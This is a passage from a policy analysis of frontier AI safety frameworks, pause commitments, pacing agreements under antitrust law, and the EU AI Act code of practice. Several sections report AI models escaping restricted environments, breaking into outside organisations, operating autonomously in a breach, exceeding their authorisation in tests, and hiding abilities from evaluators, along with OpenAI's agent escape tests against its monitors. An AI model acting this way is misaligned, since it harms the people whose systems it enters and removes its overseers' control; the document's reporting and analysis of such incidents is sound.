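- **Unknown risks.** Eight companies scored zero on having a process to find risks they have not already listed, and the other four scored 10%.
- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.
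- **Loss of control.** The median score was 6% for measures against models that act against their developers' intentions. Companies mostly describe research they hope to do.
- **Independent challenge.** Only Anthropic has a dedicated executive for these risks, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Some of the best practices come from companies that do not build the most advanced models. Companies outside the five that the study treats as leaders (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) have the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, commits to annual external audits of its compliance. A company may find this easier to promise if it is unlikely to build a model that would test the promise. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place should be treated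 with some caution.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened parts of them without a clear explanation. Under the Seoul text, companies that change their approach are supposed to publish their reasons. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it wrote only that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of when AI research becomes dangerous, and later dropped the number. Anthropic did explain its 2026 rewrite at length. The study gave its top score to Anthropic's May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since replaced. METR's *Published company policies* shows five newer versions since February 2026.

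### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more than their frameworks. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, which it chose mainly for the capability of their models rather than for signing the Seoul commitments. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

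| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its scorecard shows a C, which is consistent with how it graded the other companies. OpenAI scored slightly below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Anthropic likewise got a C+ because it fell just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

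The index covers testing as well as promises, so it reveals problems that a study of frameworks would miss. No company had run a trial with people to measure how much its flagship model helped them cause harm. Hardly any had a truly independent review of their safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it reported that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

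### What the grades reward

Both organisations, like Wang and colleagues, give credit for published text. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with a poor grade may have better practices than its documents show. They also credit a company for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence, but it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights.

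Both graders' scores also reflect their own views of the risk. Cohere leaves self-replication and other autonomous behaviour out of its framework because it considers the research on their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues quote this reasoning, yet they gave Cohere no more than 10% for explaining what it leaves out. They may have found the reason inadequate, but a grader who shared Cohere's doubts would probably have scored it higher. The institute gives companies credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, a cause the institute itself campaigns for, and on another for answering its survey.

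Preparation for existential risk counts for a sixth of the index's overall grade, and no company got more than a D+ in it. It is the most contested part of the index, and a company that considers such risks remote will do badly in it by design. If the overall grades are recalculated from the published letter grades without this area, Anthropic rises from a C+ to about a B-, but the top four companies stay in the same order.

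The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent. They still disagree on some rankings. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's panel puts Google DeepMind ahead, so small differences in rank mean little.

None of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, and differing estimates of the danger do not explain that omission. A company may have better practices than it has written down, but competitors and regulators cannot hold it to practices they do not know about. The wording of the frameworks also matters more now that EU and Californian rules refer to them.

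## Promises to stop development, made alone and made jointly

A promise to stop can put a company at a greater disadvantage than any other clause in a safety framework, because its rivals can keep working in the meantime. Anthropic made one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of AI Safety Levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

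Each level was a set of safeguards that a model needed once it reached a certain capability. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. It activated the level 3 safeguards, which mainly address chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. The promise to pause would have mattered most at level 4, where Anthropic did not yet know what safeguards it would have to build.

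### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains a general promise to pause. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop attackers backed by leading states, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

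In exchange, Anthropic promises to disclose more. Every three to six months it will publish a risk report that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a model goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

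Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to highly capable models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
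| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor with a highly capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to wait in that case, although the pressure to cut corners would be greatest then.

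Anthropic requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors before it promises to match them, so one careless competitor is enough to release it from that promise. If it had four such competitors and was independently 80% confident in each, it would be only 41% confident in all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a situation applies. In July, the appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

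### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. If one developer paused while others kept training without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a press statement.

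Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the new version. Its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported to settle the question gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards expected at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers its strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

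The argument about competitors is the strongest of these reasons to drop the pause, at least if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. The uncertainty mainly hurt its attempts to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also says its original policy had some influence on rivals, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is some evidence that other companies can follow a promise one company makes alone, though a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing development.

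Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely accuse it of breaking its word. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments can be trusted. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

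One critic, in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, says this impression came from Anthropic's own staff. He writes that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the versions for the research group GovAI, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

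The defence is right about the text, because a voluntary policy could not stop Anthropic from changing it. But if employees described the policy as binding, people outside the company had good reason to rely on it. Competitors also have little reason to count on such a promise, since Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the level at which keeping it was likely to become expensive.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

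OpenAI's promise to stop is in its Preparedness Framework, whose threshold for biological weapons works in a similar way to the one for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains the cyber threshold in the April 2025 version. A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

- With the help of tools, it finds previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, with no human involved.
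- Given only a high-level goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this promise allows OpenAI to resume development once it has written down an adequate standard.

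OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's promise to halt therefore applies unless it invokes this exception. Anthropic does not need to invoke an exception to continue, because its commitments to delay apply only once it has evidence about its competitors.

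After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, outsiders argued that OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold in its framework. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the unreleased model involved appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models over the threshold.

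Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The models had used previously unknown flaws, but perhaps not flaws "of all severity levels", which might include one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The other way to reach Critical doesn't require flaws of all severity levels, but OpenAI could question whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target or whether the attack was new.

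OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

The two sides had already argued over a lower threshold in February, when OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the High level for cyberattacks. Critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards against a model that deceives or works against its developers. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown. After the July breach, in which the models reportedly operated on their own for days, Johnson argued that this defence no longer worked.

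OpenAI first designated a model as Critical on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had met the cyber threshold. It treated the evidence about Astra as separate from the breach. So OpenAI never publicly conceded the critics' point about the models in July, and no outside body had the authority to decide whether they were right.

OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical level if it judges the safeguards to be good enough. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the threshold, to all users on several of its paid plans. Help Net Security reports that the model has the protections built for Astra.

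### When companies did stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, without a law that required it or an agreement with competitors.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach, early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and rapid progress in its own research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

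OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest planned training runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and said that stricter security had delayed its research.

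The September pause was shorter and covered more. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training and said it had found no easy way out that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors.

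OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 22 days after training resumed, twice the length of the pause. A competitor that had slowed down because OpenAI did could have spent three weeks waiting for a company that was already training again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay like this can make mutual restraint collapse.

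OpenAI has also held back a finished product. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed in November that the company had held the model back. OpenAI did release two other models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

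In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In all these cases, the company decided when to stop and what to exempt. The pauses are still evidence against the view that a leading developer will never slow down alone. Anthropic had argued in February that a company acting alone could let less careful rivals set the pace of development, yet both companies accepted delays later that year.

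But the pauses in training lasted weeks, and OpenAI's dealt largely with a danger to the company itself. A developer whose agents break into other people's systems faces angry victims and possible lawsuits, so it has selfish reasons to fix the problem. The pauses are much weaker evidence of what a company would do in the harder case Anthropic's original promise was meant for, where adequate safeguards take a year to build or most of the risk falls on strangers.

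### The proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises his argument that companies increasingly use AI to build better AI, which shortens the time between generations of models, and that safety research is not keeping up. Amodei also cited the Hugging Face breach as a sign that existing safeguards were inadequate. He wants companies to slow down enough to test and safeguard their most capable models before releasing them or using them to train successors, but he does not propose a moratorium.

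His plan has three steps. In the first, companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access to their internal systems. Anthropic committed to do this immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, they might agree that once a model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate, it must pass agreed safety tests before its developer can train it further or release it. They could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or how far they use AI to improve AI.

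Finally, the arrangement would extend to non-democratic countries, with inspections to verify compliance. Amodei considers this the hardest step.

The limits agreed between companies are the part of the plan that addresses the race directly. They would give evaluators something definite to check, but the outline does not specify a penalty for breaking them.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours. Companies that all favour slowing down could still disagree about which models to slow and by how much, because endorsing a variation does not mean accepting the same limit.

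Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the idea, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example supports the view that companies can delay a product on their own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not show that they would accept a longer delay while competitors moved ahead.

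Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle in practice. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he rejected calls to hold the technology back. Amodei tried to address the worry about losing ground to China by starting with companies in democratic countries and aiming to preserve their lead. But he acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination would "require government support" because competition law hinders them.

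### Whether rivals may agree on pace

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of their effect, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

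A court could see a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. If the court found that the pact had no other purpose, Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. The firm cites a 1990 case in which lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants jointly refused new work until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held that the joint refusal was illegal in itself, despite the lawyers' argument that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients.

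The rule of reason might not help much either, because it weighs effects on competition, not the public good in general. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they claimed that racing is unsafe.

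The antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement is much easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some relief from antitrust law. A company can also pause or admit evaluators without making any agreement with a competitor.

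American competition officials have mostly said that companies do not need an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law has room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

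*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies have nonetheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The argument continued in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether it needs special protection.

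The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of agreement. The officials' position is well supported when companies want to warn each other about attacks or share ways to detect them. In 2014 the antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. But the Mondaq analysis points out that this statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development, on capabilities or on when to release a model. Amodei wants agreements of this second kind, so the assurance that safety work is already legal does not settle whether his plan is legal.

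Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe their plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department is reportedly considering updated guidelines, which could also help. A request would have a better chance of a favorable answer if the plan were narrow, kept prices and product strategy out of the discussions, and left each company free to make its own decisions. That last condition is hard to reconcile with a shared limit on pace, which is meant to stop companies from deciding for themselves to go faster.

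Even a favourable answer from the department would not stop private lawsuits, and one has already begun. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim, nine days after Amodei's essay, that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and so may have harmed paying subscribers. The plaintiffs must prove that an agreement existed, because companies may legally act alike if each decides separately. The suit still gives the companies a reason to avoid discussing the pace of development at all, since a winning antitrust plaintiff can recover three times the damage.

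American permission would not protect the companies in Europe. In a case Loupia recalls, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement held back a technology that would have benefited the public, whereas a pacing agreement would be meant to protect people. But the case shows that European regulators can treat a deal to limit technical development as a cartel even when it does not fix prices.

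A statute is therefore the most secure route to a joint limit in the United States. Congress could exempt a defined kind of agreement from antitrust law, ideally with government supervision so that companies could not use it to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. It could also set the checkpoints itself. Companies would then not need to agree on a pace with each other, and a regulator could penalise any company that went faster than the law allowed.

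## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their competitors do. It does not limit the pace of development. The European Commission enforces these requirements through its AI Office. A code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains in detail how to meet them.

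### Which models the Act covers

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

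The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks. An open-source licence does not exempt developers from these duties (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

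The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

A company can estimate this figure before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now also improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer, which a threshold based on training does not count. The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*,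 they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the duties for general-purpose models among those that already apply.

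### Who wrote the code

The code is an example of co-regulation. In 2024 the Commission invited model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to take part, and nearly a thousand joined. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Nine of these experts drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They include Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

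The drafting took nine months. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how the chairs collected comments through a survey, the working groups and separate workshops for model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the workshops gave developers privileged access and helped them weaken the text. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act had already objected to the third draft because it made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional.

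The chairs say the safety chapter required difficult trade-offs and reflects feedback from civil society and independent experts as well as developers. The final text is stricter than the third draft in some places. *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, finds that the copyright chapter replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments. When companies look for possible systemic risks, they must now draw on a list that includes discrimination and harm to democratic processes, although they decide which of the listed risks apply to their model.

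Developers had a channel that other participants lacked, but it is impossible to tell from the drafts alone which passages developers changed. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs cautioned that text might be unchanged only because they had not yet dealt with it.

### What a company gains by signing

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for signatories to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate it in another way. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

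A company that signs the code can still be prosecuted. Samwald and colleagues write that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### How the safety chapter works

A signatory that plans to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws must finish a safety framework at least two weeks before release. The framework has to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also review the framework at least once a year, record any failure to follow it, and give reasons for every change. A signatory that weakened its framework, as Google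 DeepMind and xAI did in 2025, would now have to explain the change to the AI Office.

The company then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, then write scenarios for how each identified risk could lead to harm. In this example, one scenario might be a criminal group using the model to shut down hospitals.

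In the analysis step, testers have to give the model tools and help comparable to what the attackers in the scenario would have, and minimise the chance that it hides its abilities. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company also has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but may do so in words such as "moderate". Companies can therefore follow the code without stating a numerical limit on risk, which Stelling and colleagues found missing from the companies' frameworks.

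After that, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may also have to withdraw a model already on the market.

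This clause commits signatories to stop and, unlike OpenAI's framework, makes no exception for when a competitor behaves recklessly. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026 but was still a signatory of the code in September. But the commitment is weaker than it looks, because each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Companies must protect the model's weights against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out, and against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. They must also prepare for any other attackers they expect, possibly including states. If a model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, it is exempt from the security rules, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

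The company has to explain in a model report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that argument would fail. The report also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It is due by the day of release, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months.

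Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already passed, or the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. Testing is due by the model's release, so a company could use the model internally before the evaluators finish, as OpenAI disclosed it had done.

After release, the company must give suitable outside researchers free access for further tests. It may not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of the 12 frameworks that SaferAI scored contained such a promise.

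If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

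The company has to report even if it only suspects, with good reason, that its model caused the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the time allowed for reporting starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents badly could report months after the event without missing a deadline.

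The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller developers to which the safety chapter may never apply. xAI signed only that chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far.

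TechBriefly reported that Meta publicly refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with the Commission's claim that signing gives a company more certainty, but both could be true if the code settles how to prove compliance while using terms that are open to dispute. The code's frequent use of "appropriate" gives Meta some support. On the second complaint, Meta is free to show that it can fulfil the Act's duties with fewer measures.

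Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, four had signed the whole code, one had signed only the safety chapter, and four had signed none of it. A company could avoid the White House or Seoul commitments by refusing to sign, but the AI Act's duties apply to any of the nine that offers models with systemic risk in the EU, whether or not it signs the code.

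### The burden on European developers

Some companies object to the Act itself. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay parts of it for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models. They feared that complex and overlapping rules would make it harder for Europe to compete. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, and Mistral later signed the code.

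The code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help arranging outside tests. The safety chapter also covers so few developers that most European companies will never have to follow it. But its coverage depends on the computing threshold. If hundreds of models pass it, companies far behind the leaders may have to do work that the chairs designed for a handful of large developers.

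A group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers takes the opposite view, arguing in an open letter to EU leaders that full enforcement would benefit European companies (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Enforcement could help these companies if unsafe models from abroad would otherwise win customers by reaching the market first, but nobody has yet measured that benefit or the cost of compliance.

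### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. At a 50% chance of paying it, the expected penalty would be €600 million, or about five and a half days of turnover. The company might still gain more than that by skipping tests to release a major model a month earlier. The threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can in extreme cases restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

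The AI Office's chance of detecting violations depends on its staff. In 2025 the code's chairs called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 people just before enforcement began. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission is also setting up secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own results.

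The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. But Arab48 reports that the replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

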